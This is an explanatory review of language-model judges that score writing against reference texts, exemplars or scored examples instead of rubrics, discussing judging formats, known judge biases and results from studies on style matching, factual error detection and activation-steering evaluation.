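# Language-model judges that work from reference examples instead of rubrics

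## What it means to judge by example

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can score a piece of writing or choose between two pieces. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. They use LLM judges to compare chatbots, filter training data and produce verdicts for training other models. Usually the person who sets up the judge gives it written criteria, such as accuracy or brevity. Another approach is to give it examples instead. This appeals to people looking for a quality that is easier to show than to describe, such as a writer's voice.

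Suppose an editor has eight paragraphs by one columnist, on subjects such as a bus strike, a bad haircut and a funeral. She wants a ninth, about a broken boiler, and two language models have each drafted one. Candidate A begins "It was on a cold Tuesday in January, with guests due by evening, that the boiler finally gave out." Candidate B begins "Boiler went Tuesday. Man came, looked at it, left." The editor gives a third model the eight paragraphs and both drafts, and asks which draft is closer to the eight. She gives it no criteria, such as sentence length or humour. If the columnist writes in clipped sentences, the right answer is B, even if nearly every reader would call A the better prose.

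Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* to find out whether their method made a model write more like a given person. They showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, five of that person's texts and asked which of two candidates was more consistent with them in style. They also checked the judge on pairs of human texts, one of which really was by the author. For student emails and essays, the other text was someone else's response to the same prompt, so the judge could not identify the author by subject. News articles had no matching prompts, so they chose the article by another journalist that shared the most distinctive vocabulary with the author's. Unlike the editor, Cho and colleagues also gave the judge a list of style elements to consider.

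### The judge, its input and its verdict

In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the judge as a function, *R* = *J*(*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ), where each *C* is a candidate text to be judged and the result *R* can be a score, a ranking or a selection. Judging by example adds the examples, *E*, as an input. If we also include the request that the candidates answer, *x*, the function becomes *R* = *J*(*x*, *E*, *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ). A judge can return a plausible *R* even when *E* has no influence on it.

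Most judging formats now in use go back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. To replace some of the human voting, Zheng and colleagues proposed three formats, in which a model compares two answers, grades one answer alone, or grades an answer with a reference solution provided.

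Pointwise judging gives one candidate a score by itself. For the editor, the prompt might be:

> Here are eight paragraphs by one writer, then a new paragraph. From 1 to 10, how well does the new paragraph fit with the eight? Reply with a number.

Scoring each draft separately takes little compute, since each draft needs one call to the judge. But Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores may miss a small difference between two drafts, and will probably change more than relative verdicts when someone replaces the judge model.

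Pairwise judging shows two candidates together:

> Here are eight paragraphs by one writer, then paragraphs A and B on a new subject. Which is closer to the eight? Reply A or B.

When the judge compares every pair of candidates, the number of calls grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten drafts make 45 pairs, which take 90 calls if the editor shows each pair in both orders.

The triplet format is a pairwise judgment with the examples cut down to a single text:

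> Here is a text, then texts A and B. Which of the two is closer in style to the first? Reply A or B.

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, define the task as a function that takes one known text and two candidates and returns the candidate nearer in style to the known text. They preferred a forced comparison to a rating because psychologists have found that people's comparative judgments are more reliable than their absolute ones, though this may not hold for language models. One small choice in any comparative format is whether the judge may decline to choose. Zheng and colleagues let it declare a tie, and the main prompt of Jangra and colleagues permits the replies "Both" and "None".

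### Three jobs an example can do

Examples entered this line of work as answer keys. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 misgraded maths problems it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong working in the candidate answers misled it. So they had the judge solve each problem first, then included its solution in the grading prompt.

A judge with an answer key decides whether an answer is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup for factual questions. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns "correct" if the candidate agrees with the reference and "incorrect" if it doesn't. If the question is when the boiler failed and the key is "Tuesday", both of the editor's drafts pass, and the differences between them don't affect the verdict.

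An example can also set a standard of quality, in which case the judge decides whether a response is as good as the example. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a prompt like this, called RefEval, in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. It gives the judge one successful response to an instruction and asks which of two other responses follows that instruction better. The judge is told to check facts against the successful response and also to treat it as a model of a helpful and natural reply. The editor would be doing this if she showed the judge a fine boiler paragraph by an essayist she admires. A draft could be quite unlike the essayist's paragraph and still be as good or better.

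The eight paragraphs serve a third purpose, as a sample of a kind of writing. The judge decides whether a draft belongs to that kind. Nobody claims the paragraphs are correct or even good. If the columnist has bad habits, a faithful draft will have them too.

Much of the published evidence on judges with references concerns correctness or quality, and there are reasons not to apply it to questions of belonging. A judge applying an answer key has to ignore differences in wording, so that "Tuesday" and "the day after Monday" count as the same answer. Recognising a voice depends on those differences in wording, whatever the content. The same tendency could therefore make a judge excellent at one task and poor at the other.

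The two can differ widely even when both are called similarity. In RefMatch, their second prompt, Shi and colleagues ask the judge to pick the output that is more similar to the reference, and they describe the judge as "a semantic and stylistic matcher". Yet their rules tell it to disregard shared words and format wherever an output fails to satisfy the instruction. That is sensible if the aim is to find the better response, but for the columnist, word choice and format may be most of what the judge should match.

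A reference answer responds to the same request as the candidates, so the judge can compare them point by point. But the eight example paragraphs are about other subjects, and the judge has to work out what they have in common. All eight may be written in the first person, under 120 words long, mildly annoyed in tone and set in the same town, and nothing in the prompt indicates which of these features make up the voice.

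A strong model often knows the answer to a factual question already, so it will grade well even if it ignores the answer key. It has no such knowledge of an obscure columnist, and may fall back on a general sense of good writing, which in the boiler case would favor the wrong draft. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) offers some support for this concern. It compares GPT-4o with a method based on style embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar styles. The embeddings seemed to pick up structure and register, while the GPT-4o judge may have given more weight to coherence and quality of content. This is an interpretation of which method did better on which kinds of text, so it doesn't settle the question.

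### References, exemplars, scored examples and rubrics

Four kinds of material can go into a judge's prompt besides the candidates, and the literature does not name them consistently. These are the senses that matter here:

| Material | What it is | In the editor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | One text that answers the same request as the candidates, and answers it well | The columnist's own boiler paragraph, if he had written one |
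| Exemplars | A set of texts that share a target quality, usually written for other requests | The eight paragraphs |
| Scored example | A text together with the grade or verdict it received | An earlier draft, marked "4 out of 10" |
| Rubric | A written list of criteria | "Short sentences. Few pronouns. No moral at the end." |

The labels in published work often don't match these distinctions. Li and colleagues group references with rubrics, as rules added to the prompt, and treat human-graded examples as a separate technique. Jangra and colleagues always call their one known text a reference. That word is right when the candidates are machine-written, because the known text and the candidates all answer a request that a model reconstructed from the known text. When the candidates are human texts, the known text is an exemplar, since it is just another piece by the same author.

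Scored examples can include failures, unlike exemplars such as the columnist's eight paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues tried a judge with three worked judgments in its prompt: one in which A wins, one in which B wins and one tie. A judge can learn from such cases what failure looks like and how large a difference justifies choosing a winner. But a scored example also reflects the opinions of whoever scored it, which in that experiment was GPT-4 itself, and Zheng and colleagues were unsure whether their examples would introduce new biases.

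A judge can also turn exemplars into a rubric. In *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), the judge model, GLM-4 32B, read ten blog posts by an author and wrote five yes-or-no questions about the author's style. In a separate call, it used those questions as a rubric for a new text, without seeing any of the author's posts. In another call, it worked from an example instead, judging whether the same person could have written the new text and one of the author's posts. Sawant kept the calls apart because, when he combined them, the overall question about authorship shifted the answers about individual traits.

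### Why anyone would leave out the rubric

A rubric is useful because people can read it, argue about it, and see which item a text failed. The case for judging without one is strongest where nobody can write a good one, as with steered outputs.

Activation steering changes how a model writes without retraining it or changing its prompt. As the model produces each word, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher finds a direction in those numbers that is associated with some quality, often by comparing the activations for texts that have the quality with those for texts that lack it. The researcher then adds that direction to the activations while the model writes, which produces a steered output.

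Suppose the quality is melancholy, and the researcher found her direction from a hundred melancholy passages. If she checks the steering with a rubric item such as "expresses sadness", a text that repeats the word "sad" in every line will meet the criterion. Heavy-handed steering can produce such a text, though the hundred passages might contain the word only twice. The rubric replaces what she steered towards with her description of it. It also covers only the effects she thought of beforehand, and steering may well have others. If she instead shows the judge melancholy passages, preferably ones she did not use to find the direction, she can ask about the target without defining it first.

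Older automatic measures don't help much with this. Jangra and colleagues note that Jinghao Zhang and colleagues relied on ROUGE and BERTScore to evaluate their 2025 method for steering a model towards a user's own style. ROUGE counts words and phrases shared with a reference text, and BERTScore compares meanings. Both need a reference text for each request, and there usually isn't one for a request such as a melancholy answer to a question about tax returns.

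A judge given no rubric may still apply criteria, by forming a verbal description of the target from the exemplars and judging against that. Few published judges leave out the rubric entirely. Jangra and colleagues, for example, prompt the judge to consider tone, vocabulary, pronoun usage, quotation style and dialect, which is effectively a short rubric. A good result for such a judge is evidence about examples combined with hints, and how well the judge would do without the hints is usually unknown.

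### What a judge may bring with it

Several known faults in language-model judges can produce verdicts that have little to do with the examples. Zheng and colleagues named three of them in 2023, though two now often go by other names.

- **Position bias** is a verdict that depends on the order in which the candidates appear.
- **Length bias**, which they called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer or shorter text beyond what the target calls for.
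- **Self-preference**, their "self-enhancement bias", is a judge's favour for text by itself or a related model, beyond what quality or match justifies.

The judge's prior is broader and covers whatever the judge would believe or prefer without a reference, exemplars or rubric. For factual questions, this means the answers the model learned in training. Lee and colleagues hold that an ideal judge would set these aside and follow the reference, at least where a correct answer is defined as one that agrees with the reference. For style, it means the judge's taste, so a judge that prefers full, well-turned sentences will choose draft A. If the columnist also writes that way, the verdict will be right, but the editor won't know whether the eight paragraphs influenced it. To find out, she would need an exemplar swap, in which the judge compares the same two drafts again using eight paragraphs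 by a different writer.

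## Agreement with people when the judge is given references or scored examples

Researchers usually test a judge by collecting people's verdicts on a set of candidates, running the judge on the same candidates, and counting how often the two agree.

For pairwise judging they usually report accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the judge picks the candidate that people preferred. A judge that guesses will get about 50%. If the verdict is pass or fail and most candidates pass, a guesser can do much better than that, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which makes an allowance for chance:

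κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement two raters would reach if each gave passes at random, at their usual rate. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can match them. The experts who labelled the MT-Bench answers agreed on 81% of pairs, so a judge that reaches 80% agreement there has little room to improve.

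High agreement with people doesn't show that the judge used the examples. If the draft people pick as closer to the columnist's writing is also the better written one in 80 of 100 pairs, a judge that always picks the better written draft will agree with them 80% of the time.

A more informative test is to remove the examples, change nothing else, and measure how far agreement falls, but this gives only the net effect. If the examples correct a share *g* of the verdicts and spoil a share *h*, agreement rises by *g* − *h*. A gain of one point could mean that, in every hundred verdicts, the examples corrected one and spoiled none, or that they corrected 11 and spoiled 10.

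### Eleven judges with a reference from GPT-4o

In February 2026 Shi and colleagues published a large comparison of this kind, as a step towards using judges to train other models. Their eleven judges were open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of them, wrote one reference for each request. Shi and colleagues showed each judge every pair of candidates in both orders and averaged the two results.

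The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets with human labels. LLMBar-Natural has 100 ordinary pairs. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 in which the worse answer departs from the instruction but has superficially appealing features, such as an engaging tone or tidy formatting. Another 200 pairs came from MT-Bench, and 411 pairs of summaries written to detailed instructions came from InstruSum. The last 355 came from HREF, a benchmark whose creators had already reported that including a human-written answer in the prompt improved a judge's agreement with people.

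The two main prompts were RefEval, where the judge decides "which output is better at following the instruction", and RefMatch, where it decides "which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference".

RefEval also includes written criteria, which tell the judge to check that an answer meets every requirement, gets its facts right and leaves out explanation that nobody asked for. Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt includes the same criteria, so comparing the two prompts gives a fair estimate of the combined effect of the reference and the instructions for using it. RefMatch drops the criteria for a good answer and is therefore a purer test of judging by example, although it still has written rules about what counts as a match.

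| Prompt | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| Basic prompt plus reference | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| RefMatch | 84.6 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
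| RefEval | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

The figures are percentages, averaged over the eleven judges. Adding a reference to the basic prompt with no advice on how to use it raised agreement by only 1.7 points. RefEval beat the reference-free prompt by 5.4 points. RefMatch, which gives the judge no list of quality criteria, beat it by 4.0, so most of the benefit didn't depend on having such a list. Much of the benefit came from the adversarial pairs, where a plain, correct reference probably helped the judges resist an attractive answer that didn't follow the instruction.

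The size of the gain is a little uncertain because the paper's tables are slightly inconsistent. The reference-free results that Shi and colleagues give for each judge average 75.8%, not 73.7%. The same average for RefEval is 80.0%, which would make the gain 4.2 points.

Averages also conceal a big difference between judges.

| Judge | Reference-free prompt | RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 85.9 | +0.3 |
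| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4 | 84.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3 | 82.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8 | 85.7 | +4.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.1 | 84.9 | +4.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3 | 79.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.5 | 77.4 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 | 77.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 79.4 | +7.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7 | 73.2 | +9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2 | 69.6 | +8.4 |

The two worst judges gained more than eight points each, while the three best gained almost nothing in total. In Shi and colleagues' own figures, Qwen 2.5 14B did worse with the reference, and the difference for Llama 3.1 70B was too small to be significant. These results contradict their claim that RefEval was significantly better than the reference-free prompts for every judge.

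As the judge, GPT-4o scored 86.9% with the basic prompt, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. RefMatch scored below the basic prompt on all five datasets. GPT-4o had written the references itself, so they contained little that it couldn't have worked out without them.

This may mean that references mainly help weak judges. I think that's right for correctness and quality, but the RefMatch result may also have another cause. The people who labelled these pairs were asked which answer was better, not which was more like GPT-4o's. A judge that follows RefMatch faithfully will sometimes pick the closer answer over the better one and lose accuracy. That would be the right behaviour for the editor, who wants the closer draft.

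In a smaller experiment, one of the authors rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial pairs, working from the instructions without seeing the candidates. With RefMatch, GPT-4o's accuracy on that dataset rose from 84.2% to 85.9%, GPT-4.1's from 86.1% to 88.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 79.9% to 83.9%. GPT-4o had misjudged all 23 pairs, so its score on them had little room to fall, and the size of the gain is a poor guide to the effect of better references in general. But only the references had changed, so the verdicts must depend on them to some extent. References also raised agreement between any two of the eleven judges, from 76.6% of pairs without a reference to 81.4% with RefEval.

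On four of the datasets, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.0% with no reference, 73.5% with references from GPT-4o, and 73.1% with references from Tulu 2 7B, a much weaker model. A rough reference may be good enough for a small judge, or some of the gain may come from RefEval's extra instructions, one of which is to mark down anything that goes beyond the reference. Running the same prompt with a reference answer written for a different request would distinguish between these explanations.

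The judges in this study mostly had one reference, whereas the editor has eight examples. Shi and colleagues also tried showing three references in a single prompt and asking which candidate was more similar to the set. Accuracy averaged 76.2% on four datasets, against 77.0% for RefMatch with one reference. The three-reference prompt was slightly ahead on three of the datasets but behind on the adversarial pairs, at 67.4% against 74.1%. It has none of RefMatch's rules about what counts as a match, which apparently made the judges easier to fool. This is the closest the study comes to judging by example alone, although all three references still answer the same request as the candidates. Using each reference in a separate call and taking a majority vote worked better, but it improved RefEval by less than a point.

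### Taking away the reference or the rubric

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reference or a rubric matters more to a judge of long-form writing that has both, by removing each in turn. The judge was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. The benchmark uses professional prose in Chinese and English, including fiction, essays, reports and contracts. It has four tasks: filling in a missing passage (Cloze), writing from an outline (Expand), revising a draft (Edit), and writing a whole piece from a short instruction (End2End).

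Thirty-six annotators with writing backgrounds scored model outputs for 200 of the instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. Feng and colleagues then paired these outputs, had the judge score both outputs in each pair, and measured how often it ranked them as the annotators had.

| Judge's prompt | Cloze | Expand | Edit | End2End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
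| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered agreement by 14.5 points on average, and removing the reference lowered it by 25.5. In End2End, a strong recent model with a rubric and no reference did barely better than chance. These results differ sharply from those for GPT-4o, where references made little difference, and suggest that strong judges can still benefit from an example when the task is open-ended writing.

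The samples are probably small, though. Every percentage in the table is even, as it would be with 50 pairs per task, and the gap between the last two rows for Cloze would then be two pairs. The drop in End2End is too large to attribute to a small sample.

A bigger reservation is how the references were made. Feng and colleagues started with a piece of professional writing and worked backwards to an instruction it would satisfy. For Edit, experts compared a model's draft with the professional text and wrote revision notes for bringing the draft closer to it. Each reference therefore fits its request unusually well, which gives a judge good reason to rely on it. Someone who writes a request first and then looks for a reference may not get the same benefit. The judge without a rubric also kept a part of the prompt that Feng and colleagues call traits, so its score of 72% to 78% doesn't come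 from using an example alone.

To choose a judge for *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without a reference answer. The benchmark tests how well models help people teach and learn English as a second language. Each task has a reference answer and a list of criteria, and the judge marks each criterion as a pass or a fail. The team tried three models, using prompts that included or omitted the reference and that either asked for a plain verdict or added step-by-step reasoning and a few worked examples. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, with a prompt that included the reference and asked for a plain verdict.

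This judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 92.3% of 326 criteria, with a kappa of 0.746. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 70%, so the accuracy alone would make the judge look better than it is. Both figures measure the setup as a whole and don't isolate the effect of the reference. Edgell and colleagues chose this setup for its stability and cost as well as its accuracy, so their choice is weak evidence that the reference helped. It is no evidence about a judge without criteria, because the rubric defines every verdict.

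Their references also had flaws. Teachers and other practitioners who marked the reference answers found that the answers met only 80.9% of the criteria. A judge that treated those answers as perfect would disagree with the practitioners on about one criterion in five.

### When a correct reference misleads

Even a good reference can make a judge perform worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, to find factual errors in summaries of news articles. The summaries came from FRANK, a dataset in which people labelled each sentence as right or wrong. The judge saw each summary alone or with a human-written reference summary, the original article, or both.

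| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Precision is the share of the sentences flagged by the judge that contain a real error. Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves unflagged, so chance is 0.5. Giving the judge the article raised precision from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding the reference lowered it to 0.579, which undid 82% of the gain. With both texts, the judge caught 93% of the errors, compared with 84% with the article alone, but it also flagged more than twice as many correct sentences.

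Kumar and colleagues think this happens because a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. For example, an article might report that a bridge has closed, repairs will cost £4 million and the mayor has apologised. The reference mentions the closure and the cost, while a candidate mentions the closure and the apology. Both are faithful to the article, but a judge that checks the candidate against the reference will find no support for the apology and mark it as an error.

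The judge could have found the apology in the article, which was also in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it relied on the reference because comparing two short texts of the same kind is easier than searching a long one. They didn't test this explanation separately.

The same judge did better with a reference on questions that have a single correct answer. On 500 pairs from HaluEval, a dataset of true and invented answers, its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a reference nor background knowledge, 0.852 with the knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference's advantage is that correct answers repeat it, so the judge can recognize them by matching the text. But the judge also caught slightly more of the invented answers, 88% against 85%.

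The summary result needs some caution. It comes from one judge and one dataset, although two further runs gave almost the same figures. The authors work at a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested across the whole study met the standard they had set beforehand, though both predictions about reference summaries did. They kept their record of predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet verify when they made the predictions.

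This result also seems to conflict with the other evidence, since references helped the eleven judges on InstruSum's summaries and helped GPT-5.2 on open-ended writing. The form of the question may explain the difference. In a pairwise comparison, both candidates are likely to contain something the reference leaves out, so the penalty for extra content partly cancels. When a judge examines sentences one at a time, nothing offsets that penalty. InstruSum's detailed instructions also narrow the range of acceptable summaries. Shi and colleagues took their pairs from HREF but left out brainstorming and open questions, partly because these were more subjective, and a single reference is most likely to mislead on those requests.

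How well a reference works also depends on its purpose. Feng and colleagues' judge could use a professional essay as a standard of quality without requiring a good candidate to make the same points. The FRANK judge needed evidence of what was true, which a reference summary provides only in part. An editor who wants a judge to recognize a columnist's voice should expect the same problem if the judge treats the columnist's subjects or opinions as requirements.

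RevisEval, a 2025 method from Qiyuan Zhang and colleagues, offers one possible remedy by generating a new reference adapted to each response. The judge should then flag fewer harmless differences, but the new reference may also copy the response's mistakes.

Kumar and colleagues also tested an irrelevant source, this time on answers that a system had written from retrieved passages. They replaced the true passages with another item's passages of similar length. The share of real errors that the judge found rose from 61% to 76%, but false complaints also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 for each error-free answer, whereas the true passages reduced them to 7.5. With the wrong passages, the judge complained more about everything, and some of its complaints happened to identify real errors. Counting only the errors found would therefore have wrongly suggested that the irrelevant passages helped.

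A judge can even supply its own reference. On the HaluEval questions, it wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the judge to grade against its own idea of the answer. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this remains a guess, but it is what one would expect if the judge relies on its prior beliefs when the evidence is missing.

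### Scored examples

A scored example should teach a judge how harshly to mark, which a reference can't do. There is little evidence that judges learn this from a prompt.

In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate Llama 3 70B's answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. With no examples, nearly half of its ratings changed on a second run. They then added up to 128 earlier answers, each with GPT-4o's rating and reasons. The ratings became more consistent as they added more of these examples. Adding questions and answers without the evaluations made little difference.

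Song and colleagues argue that consistency matters most because a fully accurate evaluation is hard to get. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every answer a 7. To check quality, they had GPT-4o compare the reasons it had written with and without examples, so the test measures how GPT-4o rates its own output. Neither measure uses human judgments. GPT-4o had also assigned the grades in the examples, so at most they could make its existing way of grading more consistent.

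Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, all from 2023 or 2024, on 29 tasks such as rating the fluency of summaries or the seriousness of medical questions. For each possible grade, they put one example into the prompt whose grade human raters had agreed on. Average agreement with people rose by 0.8% for Claude and 1.14% for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4% for Llama. The results varied widely between tasks. On LLMBar-Natural, all three judges got worse, and Llama fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. On the fluency of summaries, Claude rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Van den Burg and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts may have made the instructions harder to follow.

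They got much better agreement by using human grades outside the prompt. Their method learns a table that converts the judge's grades into human ones. Write *n*ⱼ for the number of training cases in which the judge gave grade *j*, and *n*ⱼₖ for the number of those in which the person gave grade *k*. Their regression then gives the conversion from *j* to *k* a weight of

*W*ⱼₖ = *n*ⱼₖ / (*n*ⱼ + λ)

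where λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The method replaces each of the judge's grades with the human grade that has the largest weight, which is just the one that most often went with it. In the medical task, for instance, the models kept answering "non-serious" where a nurse had put "not medical", and the table learned to swap them.

With this correction, agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from below 5% to about 80% for all three judges. It is suspicious that the three models finished within a point of each other. If people gave most summaries the same grade, a table that converted nearly every score to that grade would produce this result with hardly any judgment by the models. Such uneven grading would also help explain why examples in the prompt did so little. One example for each grade shows the judge what the grade looks like but not how often people give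 it, and may even lead the judge to treat all grades as equally common.

Edgell and colleagues found that their plain prompts gave more consistent verdicts than prompts with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They added the examples and the reasoning together, so the examples may not have caused the difference.

These experiments also don't show which part of a scored example affects the judge's scores. If the editor shows the judge an old draft marked "4 out of 10", it might learn what a weak draft looks like, or it might just give lower scores. She could test this by changing the 4 to an 8 without changing the draft. New drafts could reasonably score somewhat higher, since the new mark implies a more generous scale. But if the scores also moved when she attached the mark to a draft unrelated to the columnist, the number would be influencing the judge independently of the text.

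## Tests with a known answer, built from real authors

The editor can test her judge without asking for anyone's opinion. She holds back one of the columnist's eight paragraphs and finds a paragraph on the same subject by a rival columnist. Then she shows the judge the other seven and asks which of the two paragraphs is closer to them. The right answer is the paragraph she held back, because the columnist wrote it.

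Researchers run the same test on a larger scale, using collections of text by known authors. If they repeat each test with samples from the other candidate's author (an exemplar swap), a judge that ignores the samples will choose the same paragraph both times and be right once, for an accuracy of 50%. A judge that does reliably better must be comparing the candidates with the samples, although it may be comparing their subject, length or signature instead of their style.

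### A benchmark with three levels of difficulty

Jangra and colleagues built 636 test cases from eight kinds of writing: short stories, song lyrics, news, business emails, scientific abstracts, blogs, food reviews and Reddit posts. Each case uses the triplet format, with a reference text that is usually a few hundred words long. The cases are divided into three settings, which differ in where the two candidates come from.

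- **Different domains.** The right candidate is another text by the same author. The wrong one is by someone else and is a different kind of writing, such as a news story where the reference is a food review.
- **Different authors.** Both candidates are the same kind of writing as the reference, but only one is by the same author.
- **Two model outputs.** GPT-4o wrote both candidates for the same request. For one of them it had a sample of the author's writing to imitate, and that candidate counts as the right answer.

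The judges were models from 2024 and 2025. For comparison, Jangra and colleagues also tried measures that needed less computation. These included a style embedding called StyleDistance and a machine-translation formula called BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases a text shares with a reference.

| Judge or measure | Different domains | Different authors | Two model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
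| GPT-4.1 | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |
| o4-mini | 91.7 | 75.0 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.9 | 60.8 | 52.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 47.8 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| Ministral 3B | 28.5 | 27.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 26.3 | 41.8 |
| StyleDistance | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| BLEU | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |

The figures are percentages of cases answered correctly. GPT-4.1's 96.1% in the first setting is weak evidence that it grasps an author's style, because a judge can get most of these cases right by noticing that one candidate is an email and the other a song. In the Reddit cases, the candidates also differed in length, averaging 38 words for the right ones and 410 for the wrong ones. Jangra and colleagues treat this setting as a sanity check.

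The second setting is a better test, but BLEU, which simply counts matching words, still scores 70.0%. This suggests that authors can often be identified by the words they repeat. For example, a food reviewer may write about the same brand of tea every time. GPT-4.1 scores 80.7%, which is significantly better than BLEU, but only by about eleven points.

With two model outputs, that lead shrinks to 4.7 points, or 30 cases out of 636, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). The other judges all scored below BLEU. A majority vote of BLEU and four other measures that need little computing reached 68.2%, slightly above GPT-4.1. Jangra and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that BLEU might do so well here because the source texts are older than GPT-4o's training data, so GPT-4o may have memorised some of them and repeated their phrases.

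*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, October 2026), by two of the same researchers, re-examined the measures that take little compute. People rated how well machine-written paraphrases in ten languages matched the style of a sample. LLM judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings much more strongly than the low-compute measures did. The researchers then fitted a formula for each measure to predict human ratings from its scores, and tested the formulas on new texts. With these formulas, some of the low-compute measures predicted the style ratings at least as well as the strongest judges. This test relies on human opinion instead of a known answer, but it also suggests that an LLM judge's advantage on style is smaller than it first appears.

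### Two outputs from the same model

A researcher testing a steering method is in almost the same position as Jangra and colleagues in their third setting. She has two outputs from one model for the same request, knows which one she steered, and wants to find out whether a judge can identify it by comparing both with passages that show the target quality. The best judge's score of 67.8% is therefore discouraging, but two weaknesses in the test make the score hard to interpret.

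The known answer describes how GPT-4o produced the text, but the style sample may have had no effect on it. If the sample made no difference in a share *f* of the cases, a perfect judge would have to guess on those, and its expected accuracy would be 1 − *f*/2. With *f* at 64%, a perfect judge would score 68%, about the same as GPT-4.1.

Such failures seem to be common. Jangra and colleagues asked three people to compare 396 pairs of outputs written with and without a style sample. They chose one output over the other in only 91, 35 and 43 cases, and mostly answered that both were alike. GPT-4.1's verdicts hardly agreed with even these few choices. In the study by Jangra and de Wynter, nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, tried to rewrite texts in the style of a sample, and people rated the results 1.53 out of 4 for style on average.

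The other weakness is that the output written with a sample is always the right answer. A judge can therefore beat 50% without looking at the reference, by choosing whichever text sounds less like a chatbot, while a judge that prefers polished prose may score below 50%. Neither result would show whether the judge can recognise the author.

A researcher can fix this by pairing two altered outputs. She could steer one towards melancholy and the other towards cheerfulness, then ask the judge to compare them twice, once with melancholy passages as the exemplars and once with cheerful ones. A judge that ignores the exemplars will again score exactly 50%.

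### Why small judges scored below chance

Llama 3.1 8B was right in only 15.7% of the cases with different domains, although a coin toss would get 50%. This looks as if it could recognise the right answer and chose the other one. But Jangra and colleagues counted the replies "Both" and "None", which their prompt permits, as errors. If a judge declines to choose in a share *u* of cases and is right in a share *a* of the rest, its score is

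*s* = (1 − *u*) × *a*

If a judge guesses whenever it chooses, *a* = 0.5, so a score of 15.7% means it declined to choose in 69% of cases. The replies fit this explanation, since the two smallest models answered "Both" or "None" far more often than the larger ones.

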